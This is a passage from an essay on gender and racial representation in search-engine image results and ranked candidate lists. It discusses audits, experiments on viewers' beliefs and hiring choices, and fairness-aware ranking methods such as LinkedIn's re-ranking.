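Noble mainly argues against the belief that search results simply mirror society. In 2013, a United Nations campaign placed Google's suggested searches, such as "women should stay at home", over photographs of women's mouths to show how common sexism was. Noble objects that the campaign blamed users and left out Google. In her account, results also depend on advertisers, on businesses that pay to make their pages easier to find, and on Google's own commercial interests. Where popularity does matter,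 it works against minorities, who are too few to outweigh how other people portray them. Misrepresentation also hurts them more, because others are quicker to judge them as members of a group than as individuals.

If this is right, the loop is worse than its second step implies, because people who can pay to be found may make the results even more skewed than the unjust world they reflect. But Noble's central example, the query "Black girls", already specifies race and gender, so it is not an open-ended people query and its problem isn't one of proportions. Every picture on the page could have matched the query, and no quota for women or for Black people would have improved the results. In Social Science Space's interview *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024), she instead called for more search engines with separate purposes, some curated by librarians, scholars and teachers, so that people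 could tell trustworthy information from advertising.

Habgood-Coote develops Noble's critique using the philosopher Charles Mills's idea of white ignorance. Mills argued that modern European states professed equality while following an unwritten "racial contract", which gave white people privileged access to the bodies, land and resources of everyone else. White ignorance is the pattern of misunderstanding that maintains and hides this hierarchy. Its sources include false information, demeaning images and the questions people learn to ask or ignore.

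Habgood-Coote argues that search engines are part of the social system that produces white ignorance. Their results reflect the queries and websites of a racist society, and then guide what people in it think and do. This loop is wider than the one about professors, because it includes false claims and suggested searches as well as the mix of faces. In 2022, he repeated some of Noble's searches. Google now returned ordinary headshots for "Black girls", but many of its pictures for "Asian girls" were sexualised, as were some for the Italian "ragazze nere" ("black girls"), the first of which came from a white supremacist site. He concludes that fixing queries one at a time isn't enough and that the lasting remedy is political, though better human moderation would reduce the harm in the meantime.

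One can believe that discrimination has kept women out of professorships without accepting Mills's much larger theory. Habgood-Coote's searches don't measure how much search engines add to what people absorb from films, schools and conversation, but they show that demeaning results persisted in some languages years after Google had cleaned up the most famous English example.

### The mix in a fairer world

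If the actual mix is objectionable because injustice produced it, the natural replacement is the mix that would exist without the injustice. This may be close to equal shares for gender, because there are about as many women as men, but it usually isn't for ethnic groups, which differ in size.

Habgood-Coote reports that Black people made up 5.6% of Google's American workforce in 2023 and about 12.5% of the American population. Suppose, for simplicity, that injustice explains the whole difference. A results page showing twenty of Google's American employees would then include one Black person if it matched the actual workforce, two or three if it matched the workforce as it would be without that injustice, and five if it gave equal shares to four ethnic groups. The argument from unjust causes supports showing two or three, so it is an argument for representative diversity that uses an imaginary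 reference population.

Nobody can measure the proportions a fairer world would have, and people who agree that discrimination partly explains today's proportions may disagree about how much it explains. For gender, equal shares are a reasonable approximation in professions with a long record of excluding women, but a poor one where the groups being compared differ greatly in size.

The argument also gives no reason to raise the share of a group that is rare for innocent reasons. Few surgeons in Canada may come from Iceland because few people in Canada do. Nor does the argument give a reason to raise the share of an opinion that few people hold because of the evidence, as in the split among climate scientists that Steel and colleagues discuss. Icelandic surgeons might still have a claim to appear occasionally, because if people never saw one and concluded that Icelanders don't become surgeons,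 the results page could create an injustice. A few appearances would be enough to prevent that, so the group wouldn't need an equal share.

Justice may sometimes call for going beyond the mix a fairer world would have. Normic over-representation means deliberately showing an excluded group more often than equal shares would. The model's page with 70% women is an example, and it made up for ongoing discrimination elsewhere. Porter and Serra's classroom visits were similar, since both speakers were women but less than half of the students were. The visits didn't reduce men's interest in economics.

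Showing equal numbers of men and women is enough if a company only wants its own pages to stop adding to the exclusion of one sex from a profession. Over-representing that sex makes sense if the company wants to counteract what others do, but only while the exclusion continues and if pictures have enough influence to offset it. Once the exclusion ended, continued over-representation would push the profession past an even split.

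A company would also have to decide for each occupation which group to over-represent. If men's higher standing made them the norm even for "nurse", a page of twenty women would score highest on the normic concept. But that page would reinforce the expectation that nursing is women's work. If that expectation steers women away from other careers, the argument from unjust causes supports showing more male nurses.

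### Objections to a corrected page

A page that shows ten women among twenty chief executives may hide an inequality that people need to know about. Someone who thinks women already run half of all companies has little reason to support changes in how boards recruit. Mills's work makes this worry more pressing. According to Habgood-Coote, Mills holds that white ignorance conceals itself partly through "strategic colour-blindness", a refusal to engage with questions about racial inequality. A company that only evened out its pictures could add to the ignorance it meant to reduce.

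Defenders of the corrected page can reply that a company could print the actual share of women above the pictures. A written figure is more precise than a count of the pictures, and the text could also explain how the share came about, which pictures can't do, though it would help only people who read it.

This objection holds only if people learn from the mix of pictures, and the feedback loop depends on much the same thing. If people learn very little from the mix, a balanced page hides little and a skewed page does little harm. The objection is strongest if pictures change people's estimates of how many women do a job without changing their sense of who belongs in it, because a balanced page would then mislead them and achieve nothing. Research on the effects of search results therefore needs to measure both effects.

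Another possible objection to a corrected page, that the women on it are tokens, applies at least as well to a representative page. Steel and colleagues note that when one dominant group makes up most of a population, representative diversity can look like "abject tokenism" from an egalitarian or normic standpoint. One woman among nineteen men looks more like a token than ten women among ten men. Still, ten women can be tokens if the engine meets its quota with clip art or the same few stock-photo models. The engine could fix this by showing better pictures, but only if publishers have produced them.

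A balanced page can also lead to demeaning material. Canca points to the websites behind the pictures and to the engines' search suggestions. When she searched for female professors, Google's first suggestion was "clipart", and Bing's top four included "crazy" and "cartoon". Google did little better for "male professor", suggesting "stock photo" and "model". These are good reasons to look beyond the count of faces, but not to prefer a skewed page, which can have the same links and suggestions.

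People who accept the whole loop may still ask who appointed a search company to reform the professions. Nobody elected it, it keeps its ranking methods secret, and Google handled over 85% of the world's searches when Canca was writing, so most people see whatever mix Google prefers. One reply comes from the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who argues, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics*, that search engines unavoidably make editorial judgments about what to collect and how to present it. A company that leaves its image results as they are therefore still exercises editorial control.

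That doesn't entitle the company to pursue any aim it likes. Goldman defends editorial control because it improves results for users, and many users wouldn't count social reform as an improvement. The company has a stronger case for showing equal numbers of men and women, to avoid adding to an injustice, than for over-representation. Either policy requires evidence that the company's own pages do harm, and over-representation also requires it to judge how far each profession is from a fair mix and how much to correct for the gap. Noble's proposal for several search engines with different purposes would make either choice less worrying, because no single company's idea of fairness would reach nearly everyone.

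## Are real results skewed, and do they change what people believe?

The feedback loop depends on two claims: that search engines show too few women, and that people who see those pages change their beliefs or choices. Researchers test the first claim with audits, in which they run searches, count the women and men in the pictures, and compare the result with a workforce, a general population or an even split. They test the second with experiments, in which they show people different pages and then ask them questions.

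### Searches for occupations

In an influential early audit, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson collected the top 100 Google images for 96 occupations in July 2013 and paid online workers to label the people in them as women or men. They kept 45 occupations after dropping searches that returned few usable pictures, such as "dishwasher", which mostly returned machines. They applied a representative standard, comparing the share of women in the pictures with women's share of each job in American labour statistics.

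The pictures slightly underrepresented women. For a job in which half of the workers are women, the researchers' model predicts about 45% women in the results, with a margin of error from 39% to 48%. They also found signs of stereotype exaggeration, in which an occupation's majority group appears as an even larger majority. The evidence for exaggeration is weaker, because a model that included it fitted the data better than one without it, but not by quite enough to pass the usual statistical test (p = 0.06). In jobs that men dominate, both effects reduce the share of women shown, while in jobs that women dominate they roughly cancel out.

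Kay and colleagues also had people rate the pictures. Raters thought the people pictured looked more professional, competent and trustworthy when they belonged to the majority gender in the job. Many of the pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures, and the women in them almost certainly didn't work in construction. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference in ratings came from the pictures and how much from the raters' own stereotypes. If it came from the pictures, the difference is an example of what Mitchell and colleagues call a lack of inclusion.

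The University of Washington later described this audit as finding too few women for "CEO", but the paper reports trends across the 45 jobs and has no separate figure for that query. In *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, Lam, Wojcik and colleagues (2018) found that women were 10% of the people in Google's image results for "chief executive" in the summer of 2018, compared with 28% of American chief executives.

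Lam and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used software to label the people in more than 10,000 pictures for 105 occupations. Women were 40% of the people shown and 46% of the workers in these jobs. Their share of the pictures was lower than their share of the workers in 57% of the jobs and higher in 42%. The gap averaged 33 percentage points in the ten jobs where women were most underrepresented, and 12 points in the other fifty where they were underrepresented.

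Women also appeared further down the page, with the first woman in position 3.7 on average and the first man in position 2. In a separate comparison of 18 countries, the first woman in the results for "CEO" was in about 16th place and the first man in about 2nd. Under the logarithmic discount, 16th place gets less than half the exposure of 2nd.

The 2018 audit is evidence against stereotype exaggeration. One gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, but made up at least 80% of the people pictured in only 21% of the searches. For example, women were 9% of the plumbers pictured and 2% of actual plumbers. Labelling errors could explain much of this. The software that labelled gender was right about 88% of a sample of real search results. If it mistook 7% of the male plumbers for women, a page that matched the trade exactly would seem to have about 9% women. Such errors can't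 explain the shortage of female chief executives, because mistaking men for women would make the shortage look smaller.

*An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with workforce figures for 2020 and added race. Results for a job with 50% women showed 42% women, and results for a job with 22% people of colour showed 16% people of colour. The researchers saw little improvement since the 2013 searches, and 42% is within the earlier audit's margin of error.

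Gleason and colleagues summarise this audit as finding that white people were even more over-represented than men. On these figures, that depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of each group's share. Women fell short by 8 percentage points and people of colour by 6, but the shortfall was 16% of women's share and 27% of that of people of colour.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) did the largest of these audits, *Online images amplify gender bias*. In August 2020 they collected 349,500 Google images for 3,495 social categories, including jobs such as "nurse" and roles such as "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. When their results are converted to percentages, women averaged about 46% of the workers and 42.5% of the faces in the 685 occupations they could match with labour statistics. This 3.5-point gap is much smaller than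 the one for chief executives, but an average over hundreds of jobs can hide many large gaps in both directions.

Guilbeault and colleagues also asked 2,500 people which gender they expected to find in each category. Averaged over all categories, the pictures leaned towards men by about one percentage point more than these answers did. This comparison covers far more than occupations, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but it suggests that Google's pictures were close to what people expected.

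Most of this evidence is American. In Britain, LSE's *How well do Google image results represent reality* (2015) compared the gender balance in Google's image results with census figures for broad groups of occupations. The majority gender in the images usually matched the census, but the proportions weren't close enough to be accurate.

### The "CEO" correction

According to the University of Washington, Google's results for "CEO" matched the labour statistics a few years after the first audit. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah tested how far the correction extended. They searched for ten occupations, first by name and then with "United States" added, and collected up to 200 pictures for each query.

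Adding a country to the query undid the improvement. On Google and Bing, "CEO United States" returned almost only men, and "CEO UK" returned only men. The query's wording also changed the gender mix on Baidu, Naver and Yandex, the large Chinese, South Korean and Russian engines. Shah compared correcting one query at a time to whack-a-mole.

The engines' results came closest to American labour statistics for the query "CEO", but didn't match them for "CEO United States". On the representative view, this failure is more striking than it first seems, because adding "United States" largely specifies the reference population, which "CEO" alone leaves open.

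Feng and Shah treat those statistics as the truth that results should match, so their measure would have counted equal numbers of men and women in the results for "CEO" as bias. Their finding still matters to egalitarians, because a company that corrected individual queries to an even split could also leave similar queries uncorrected.

They also tested three re-ranking algorithms, including the random shuffle. All three reduced the gap for "CEO United States", where it was large, but only the algorithm that used the labour statistics reduced the small gap for "truck driver United States". This suggests that a method that only breaks up runs of similar pictures can help on a very skewed page, but a method must use the target itself to get close to it.

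### Searches for anyone else

Researchers chose all these occupations themselves. Gleason and colleagues instead recorded what 643 Americans typed into Google Images and Bing Images in late 2020. Of 54,070 different queries, 1,481 (less than 3%) were open-ended people queries. The true share is a little higher, because the team removed searches that returned sexual pictures. More than 30% of the open-ended queries were about fashion, such as "tuxedo". Art, children and sports came next, with 5–10% each.

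In August 2022, they ran the queries again and had people label the faces in the top 15 results for a sample of 220 queries. Overall, both engines showed women and men about equally often. Sports results seemed to have too few women and fashion results too many, but with at most 20 queries per category, the share of women in neither category differed reliably from their 50.4% share of the population.

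The results were much less balanced for skin tone and age. On a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), the most common skin tone was 2, and about two thirds of the pictures showed people at 3 or below. More than 80% of the people looked 40 or younger. In eleven of the fifteen largest categories, the average age was below the American median of 38.9, though this is to be expected for searches about children.

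Gleason and colleagues compared the results for gender and age with census figures, which is a representative standard. They had no population figures for skin tone, so they used 5.5, the midpoint of the scale. A page with equal numbers of people at each of the ten tones would average 5.5, but a page that matched the American population exactly might fall well short of it. The skin-tone finding therefore shows that the results leaned heavily towards light skin, but not how far they departed from the make-up of the country.

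For the query "person", the representative and egalitarian standards require nearly the same gender balance, because women are about half of the people in nearly every country. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, ran this search on Google in the main language of each country, covering 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 three months later. In the later round, about 90% of the people shown in the results for Hungary and Turkey were men. The results for Iceland and Finland had roughly equal numbers of men and women, and those for Belgium had about 70% women.

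Men's share of the pictures tended to be higher in countries that scored worse on the World Economic Forum's index of gender inequality, with a correlation of about 0.5 in each round. These results fail both the representative and egalitarian standards, since neither would allow 90% men for "person". They also show how a page can reflect inequality without reflecting any population, because the index measures pay, schooling, health and political power, not the number of women. Figures for single countries deserve some caution, because the correlation between rounds was only 0.60 for the 30 countries in both.

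Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, searched for "person" and "intelligent person" on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex and also found too few women. They measured how large each person's face was relative to the rest of the visible body, and found that men's faces were more prominent. Earlier experiments had linked prominent faces to higher ratings for intelligence and ambition, so a page with equal numbers of men and women could still portray the men more favourably.

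### One set of results, two verdicts

In a 2026 article about politicians, *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova distinguished between the two standards. In August 2023, they searched Google Images for the parliaments of 56 countries, adding the word "person" to avoid pictures of buildings. Women were 29% of the people shown for lower or single chambers and 28% for upper chambers. The results were biased by an egalitarian standard because both figures are far below half. By a representative standard, they weren't biased against women on average, because both figures are slightly above women's average share of the world's parliaments, 26.7%.

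The match was looser for individual parliaments. Of the 84 chambers, 20 had reliably too few women in their results and 21 had too many. The share of women in the results for the United States Senate was 5.8 percentage points too low. When the researchers repeated the audit in 11 countries in March 2024, each additional percentage point of women in a chamber was associated with only half a point more in its pictures, rather than the full point that accurate results would have shown.

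Parliaments may also be unusually easy for image results to represent accurately. The pictures in the first round contained about nine people each, so many were probably photographs of sittings or groups of members, which show something close to a parliament's actual makeup. Chief executives are rarely photographed together, so a search engine has to represent them as a group using separate portraits.

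The newest data in these audits are from March 2024 and cover only politicians. The occupation figures come from searches in 2013, 2018 and 2020. They are good evidence that search engines have shown too few women for many jobs, but the 10% for "chief executive" comes from Google in 2018, and today's figure may be very different.

### Do viewers change their estimates?

Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a page of eight pictures with an altered gender mix and asked again. They mixed in questions about the occupation's prestige, growth and usual education to make their purpose less obvious.

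People's first estimates were quite good, with the real shares accounting for about 72% of the variation in them. This weakens one form of the accuracy argument, in which searchers depend on the results page to learn who does a job.

The altered pages moved people's estimates slightly. The often-quoted but easily misread figure of 7% is the weight of the page's gender mix in a statistical model of people's second estimates, in which their first estimates had a weight of about 80%. A page with only women therefore raised estimates by about 7 percentage points compared with a page with only men. Going from 10% women to 50% would raise them by less than 3 percentage points.

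Rohrbach and colleagues found a larger effect for politicians. They showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a page of results for their own lower chamber, with either equal numbers of women and men or one woman for every nine men. Everyone had to look at the page for at least 20 seconds. The two groups' estimates then differed by about 11 percentage points in each country.

A second experiment, with 781 Americans, left out the initial question in case it had influenced the later answers. The effect for women was again more than 11 points. A page with few non-white politicians also lowered estimates of their share by about 11 points.

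The pages in these experiments differed by 40 percentage points in their share of women, so each percentage point of difference moved estimates by about 0.28 points. That is four times the effect in the study of occupations. People may have firmer ideas about who works as a nurse than about who sits in parliament, and the compulsory 20 seconds probably made participants look at the page more closely than most searchers do.

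The two results give a rough range for how far the "CEO" page could move people's estimates. The table shows how far each page would move them compared with a page that matched the profession, assuming that 28% of chief executives are women and that the effect is proportional to the change in the page.

| Women on the page | With the effect found for occupations | With the effect found for politicians |
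|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 points lower | 5 points lower |
| 28% | No difference | No difference |
| 50% | 1.5 points higher | 6 points higher |

An even page makes people think business is more equal than it is, by about as much as Google's 2018 page made them think it less equal. If only accuracy matters, the two pages are about equally bad, which supports mirroring over equal shares. But if the smaller effect is closer to the truth, neither page misleads people much, and accuracy is a weak argument against either.

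Comparing pages in this way also leaves out what people believed beforehand. In the first experiment on politicians, the average estimate of people who saw an even page was within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth, although women held far fewer than half of the seats. The average estimate of those who saw mostly men was off by 11 points. People who saw the even page were right on average because they combined its mix with what they already thought instead of copying it, though their individual answers varied widely.

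The researchers didn't test a page that matched each parliament, so such a page might have done as well or better. Still, their result undermines the assumption that an accurate page produces the most accurate beliefs. If people initially underestimate the share of women in parliament, a page that overrepresents women could bring them closer to the truth than an exact match would.

Mistaken estimates can also affect political judgments. Rohrbach and colleagues calculated that, by lowering estimates of women's share, the mostly male page lowered ratings of how electable women are by 0.17 on a scale from −5 to 5, and people's sense that government listens to them by 0.19 on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, that sense didn't fall among Republicans. Both effects are small, and the calculation assumes that nothing else links people's estimates to their political judgments.

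### Do they change who seems to belong?

A page can also change what a word brings to mind without changing anyone's estimate of a percentage. This was Munton's concern, and Guilbeault and colleagues tested something close to it with 423 Americans. For 22 occupations, one group found and uploaded pictures from Google Images, and another found written descriptions in Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. All participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men.

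The picture group's gender associations were 0.06 stronger, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of the text group or the group that looked up apples. The difference was much larger for some occupations. On a scale where −1 means entirely female, the text group rated "model" −0.32 and the picture group rated it −0.62. Reading descriptions had no detectable effect compared with looking up apples, probably because text can leave out gender more easily than a photograph can.

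Participants used Google and chose their own pictures, which makes the experiment more realistic than one with invented pages. But it can't separate the effect of the mix of pictures on the page from the effect of looking at pictures at all. The experiment therefore gives a reason to worry about image search, but it doesn't show which mix would be better.

The participants also took a test of how quickly they paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group, but not reliably stronger than the text group. Three days later, the picture group was still the only one that differed from the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive because researchers dispute how reliable such tests are. In the experiments on estimates, researchers questioned people right after they saw the page, so those experiments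 can't show whether the change lasts even three days.

Vlasceanu and Amodio avoided people's existing ideas about jobs by using ones that most Americans don't know, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). They showed 130 people pages for four such jobs, with either nine men for every woman or equal numbers. They then asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, with no option to answer that both were equally likely. Participants chose the woman 31% of the time after a mostly male page and 58% after an even one.

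The participants then saw photographs of a male and a female applicant and chose which one to hire. They were about 24 percentage points more likely to pick the woman if they had seen the even page. Around two thirds of this effect seemed to come from their new belief about who usually does the job. Another experiment, with 128 people, compared mostly male pages with pages showing 70% women and found a larger effect on hiring.

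These are by far the largest effects in any of the experiments, partly because the participants knew nothing about the job except what they had just seen, and nothing about the applicants except their faces. The experiment shows that pictures can influence a hiring decision when people have little other information. Search engines probably have a much smaller effect on real appointments, because a committee that hires a professor knows the profession and has read the applications.

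The hiring result also favours egalitarian diversity, whereas the results on estimates favour representative diversity. Suppose that nine in ten lapidaries are men. The mostly male page would then be accurate, but people who saw it would still be less likely to hire a woman who was just as good at cutting gems. Showing equal numbers of men and women would prevent this. If the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, it is a reason to depart from the real proportions even when everyone already knows them.

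Metaxa and colleagues studied people who might take up a job rather than those who might hire them. They showed participants pages with different proportions of women and people of colour and asked them about the occupation. According to Gleason and colleagues' summary, these proportions affected participants' interest in the job, how inclusive it seemed and whether they expected to feel valued in it. The effects depended on participants' own gender and race.

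This gives some support to equal shares, but it doesn't show that they are best. If a woman feels more welcome in a field as the share of women on the page rises, she may feel more welcome still at 70%, while a man may feel less welcome. An even page is then a reasonable compromise between different viewers. Also, a woman who expects to be undervalued in a field with nine men for every woman may be right, and a page that reassures her without changing the field could leave her worse informed about a career she is considering.

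The experiments suggest that pictures change both people's estimates and their sense of who belongs. This weakens the objection that balanced pages hide inequality, which would be strongest if pictures changed only the estimates. A company therefore can't assume that a balanced page leaves people's estimates accurate, or that showing groups in their real proportions won't harm the people who appear rarely.

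### Which results do people prefer?

Kay and colleagues also asked people to choose one of eight pictures to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation, and to rate how well the whole set matched the search. People tended to choose pictures of the gender that made up most of the occupation. For an occupation that was 90% male, the odds of choosing a particular picture of a man were roughly twice those for a picture of a woman. The researchers controlled for how professional and attractive the people pictured looked, so the poor quality of some pictures of women doesn't fully explain this preference. Male and female participants had similar preferences.

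The ratings followed the same pattern. In the researchers' model, if 10% of the people in a job are women, replacing a results page that matches the workforce with one that shows equal numbers of women and men roughly halves the odds of a higher rating. Someone who thinks a search engine should give users what they want could take this as an argument for matching the workforce.

But the preference goes beyond the real proportions. In the same model, a page with only men gets a slightly better rating for this job than one with 10% women. A search engine that followed these ratings would exaggerate stereotypes, which neither the representative nor the egalitarian view supports.

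Kay and colleagues expected that matching a page of image results to the gender mix of a job's workforce would lower a search engine's ratings only slightly, because the results in 2013 were already fairly close to that mix. They thought a page split evenly between men and women could also avoid a large drop if its pictures of the minority gender looked as professional as the others. They suggested that people might come to prefer evenly split pages as their idea of the job changed, but they didn't follow anyone long enough to find out.

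Feng and Shah cite a 2018 study in which more sexist users were less likely to perceive gender bias in image results. User complaints are therefore a poor guide to how skewed a page is.

Search terms are further evidence of what people want. Gleason and colleagues found that people were more likely to include a word for gender or ethnicity when they refined a search than when they began it, such as by changing "fall outfits" to "fall outfits for women". Black participants used the word "Black" in about 10% of their searches for people, compared with about 1% for everyone else. Only 49 of the participants were Black, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference suggests that the default results often didn't show them what they were looking for. Judging the default page by average ratings would give these users little weight, because they are a small part of the search engine's audience.

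## What changes when the results are people competing for a chance?

On hiring and freelance platforms, a high place benefits the person who gets it, and whoever moves up pushes somebody else down. A freelancer who comes up first when someone searches for help with moving house may earn a day's pay, while a surgeon whose portrait turns up in a search for "surgeon" gains almost nothing. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, contrast this kind of ranking with finding a book in a library. Job candidates have a stronger claim to an employer's attention than books have to a reader's.

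The comparison with a dictionary doesn't help here, because a recruiter who searches for "electrician" is looking for people to hire, not an illustration of the word. An image page that needs five women can use any five suitable portraits, and the choice matters little to the women in them. On a shortlist, every candidate can ask why someone else got the place. Telling a man who missed out that being male isn't part of the definition of an electrician wouldn't answer that question.

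### A hundred candidates, ten places

Suppose 100 equally qualified people, 20 of them women, want a job, and the platform shows ten of them to the recruiter. The platform decides how many women to show, then draws names at random within each sex. The last column of the table shows how often a lottery among all 100, ignoring gender, would produce the same number of women.

| Women shown | Each woman's chance | Each man's chance | How often a lottery gives this |
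|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 11.25% | 27% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 15% | 8.75% | 21% |
| 4 | 20% | 7.5% | 8% |
| 5 | 25% | 6.25% | 2% |

With proportional display, two women appear and everyone has a 10% chance of being shown. With equal shares, five women appear, so each woman has four times the chance of an equally qualified man.

Equal shares don't depend on how common each group is, which made them appealing for "doctor". Here, that means a candidate's chance depends on how many others of the same sex apply. If 50 of the 100 candidates were women, each woman would have a 10% chance. If five were, each would be certain of a place, and if only four were, the platform couldn't fill the quota.

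The case for proportional display also differs from the case for a representative image page. It rests on equal chances for individuals, which produce two women in ten on average, and doesn't require anyone to believe that the list is a sample of anything. The lottery gives everyone the same 10% chance without any data on gender.

A platform might still prefer a proportional rule, because real rankings use scores, and scores can be biased. But a single list with no women is weak evidence of bias, since a fair lottery produces one about 10% of the time. Three such lists in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is below one in a thousand. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) builds this reasoning into a test that classifies a ranking as unfair only if a fair draw from the same pool would rarely produce it. It also describes affirmative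 action as a weighted lottery. In the example, if each woman had four times the weight of each man, first place would be equally likely to go to a woman or a man.

Someone still has to decide who counts as the pool. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga list three options for an admissions decision: the general population, graduates in relevant fields and previous applicants. In the example, matching the general population would mean five women, the same number as equal shares. The argument from individual chances supports defining the pool as the people who could get this job. That is a better basis for choosing a reference population than any available for image search, but only if the pool and the measure of merit are themselves fair.

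### When the scores or the pool are unfair

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know, such as ability, from what they can measure, such as a test score. Nobody observes ability directly, so any claim that a selection rule is fair depends on an assumption about how the two are related. They describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews.

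On the view Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", scores reflect ability apart from small errors, so it is fair to treat people with similar scores similarly, whatever mix of groups results. On the view they call "we're all equal", ability has nearly the same distribution in every group, so a gap in scores between groups comes from the measurement. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American university entrance test, worked differently for African American students. On this second view, a rule that gives all groups the same distribution of outcomes avoids discrimination, but if the groups do differ in ability, it discriminates against the group that performs better.

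More data of the same kind won't show which view is right. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) treats the outcome a person deserves as a hidden variable, and warns that recorded decisions, such as a bank's past loan approvals, may already contain unfairness. A system that learns from those decisions can reproduce the unfairness.

Suppose the 100 candidates take a test, and nine men and one woman get the top ten scores. Someone who thinks the test is accurate will accept a list with one woman. Someone who thinks the groups are equally able despite the scores will want two women, so that the list includes the same fraction of the women as of the men. Neither view supports choosing five women, because equal ability doesn't imply equal numbers of candidates.

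Friedler and colleagues also allow another reading of "we're all equal", in which groups may differ in measured ability but the decision should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as bad schools. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but an employer who corrects a faulty test loses nothing, while one who overlooks a real difference in skill hires people who are, for now, less good at the job. That may be reasonable for a university place or an apprenticeship, which is meant to develop ability. It is harder to defend when hiring a surgeon who will start operating right away.

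An argument for choosing five women has to rest on how the pool was formed. Suppose that discrimination at earlier stages kept 60 women out of the profession, and that without it there would have been 80 qualified women alongside the 80 men. Ten places among 160 people would have given each person a 6.25% chance. Equal shares give each man that same chance, so he is no worse off than he would have been in the fair pool. But the 60 missing women get nothing, and their chances go to the 20 women who did get in, who now have a 25% chance each. Equal shares therefore correct the total for women without compensating the women whom discrimination hurt most. The best defence of the policy is that it may help more women to enter the profession later, which depends on evidence about the profession and not on what anyone on the list is owed.

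### LinkedIn's representative ranking

LinkedIn sells a search tool called Recruiter, which finds members who meet an employer's criteria and ranks them by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company added a gender target to this ranking. For each search, the target is the gender mix of all the members who meet the recruiter's criteria. If 20% of the matching sales associates in Anchorage are women, about 20% of the top results should be women. The system enforces this by setting a minimum and maximum count for each gender at each point down the list.

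LinkedIn tested the change for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of users. A random half saw the re-ranked lists and the rest saw the original ones.

| Measure | Original ranking | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

A negative skew means a shortfall, so the worse-off gender had roughly 77% of its target share before the change and 99% after it. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly, and LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

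The 33% may make the original ranking look worse than it was, because a list counts as representative only if it meets the minimum at every position. If 20% of the pool are women, the first five places must include a woman, and a fair lottery would fail that one requirement about a third of the time. Geyik and colleagues chose this rule over statistical tests partly because it is easier to explain.

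The target also takes the recruiter's criteria as given. If a recruiter demands ten years without a career break, the matching pool may contain few mothers, and the re-ranked list will then contain few as well. Geyik and colleagues report total messages, not how many went to women or who got hired. Their test shows that a large platform can meet a proportional target without losing business, but not whether women gained jobs from it.

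Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) looked at that next step in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*. They recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers and choose four freelancers from lists of ten. Each list had seven men and three women, with profiles taken from the freelance site TaskRabbit. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, which put most of the women in the lower half. Others saw a random order or one produced by LinkedIn's algorithm with a target of 42% women, the share on TaskRabbit overall. The table shows how often the participants' first choice was a woman.

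| Task | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | LinkedIn's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

Women made up 30% of each list, so the algorithm gave each person a nearly equal chance of being chosen first. A random order achieved much of the same gain. The algorithm made less difference across all four choices, raising women's share for moving jobs from 23% to 29%. It also helped less when the women on the list had completed far fewer tasks than the men.

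The number of women on a list matters as well as their position. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, asked more than 4,900 people to pick four of eight equally qualified candidates, with the share of women set at 25%, 50% or 75%. When half the candidates were women, the picks showed no detectable gender bias in ten of the fourteen occupations, including plumber and orthopaedic surgeon. Participants still favoured women as nannies and as obstetrician-gynaecologists. In most jobs, then, the share of women picked reflected the share shown. A shortlist with five women instead of two therefore transfers real opportunity from men to women, which gives anyone who favours equal shares a reason to want them here and gives the men in the example a reason to object. Such a shortlist may also be impossible in practice, since women were under 4% of American plumbers.

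### Exposure in proportion to merit

In the example, a list with women in ninth and tenth place meets the proportional target by count, but the two women get only 13% of the exposure under the usual logarithmic weights. Singh and Joachims propose requiring rankings to share out exposure fairly.

They imagine six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, meaning that 80%, 79% and 78% of employers would find them relevant, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by relevance puts the men in the top three places, so a gap of three percentage points in average relevance leaves the women with about 45% less exposure. (The paper says 30%, but its own weights give 45%.)

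One remedy is to give both groups the same average exposure. In a version of the example with almost the same scores, this lowers the usefulness of the ranking by less than half a percent. But the rule ignores relevance, so if the women's scores fell to nearly zero it would still put a woman in roughly every second place. Singh and Joachims therefore offer a rule that ties exposure to merit:

average exposure of women / average relevance of women = average exposure of men / average relevance of men

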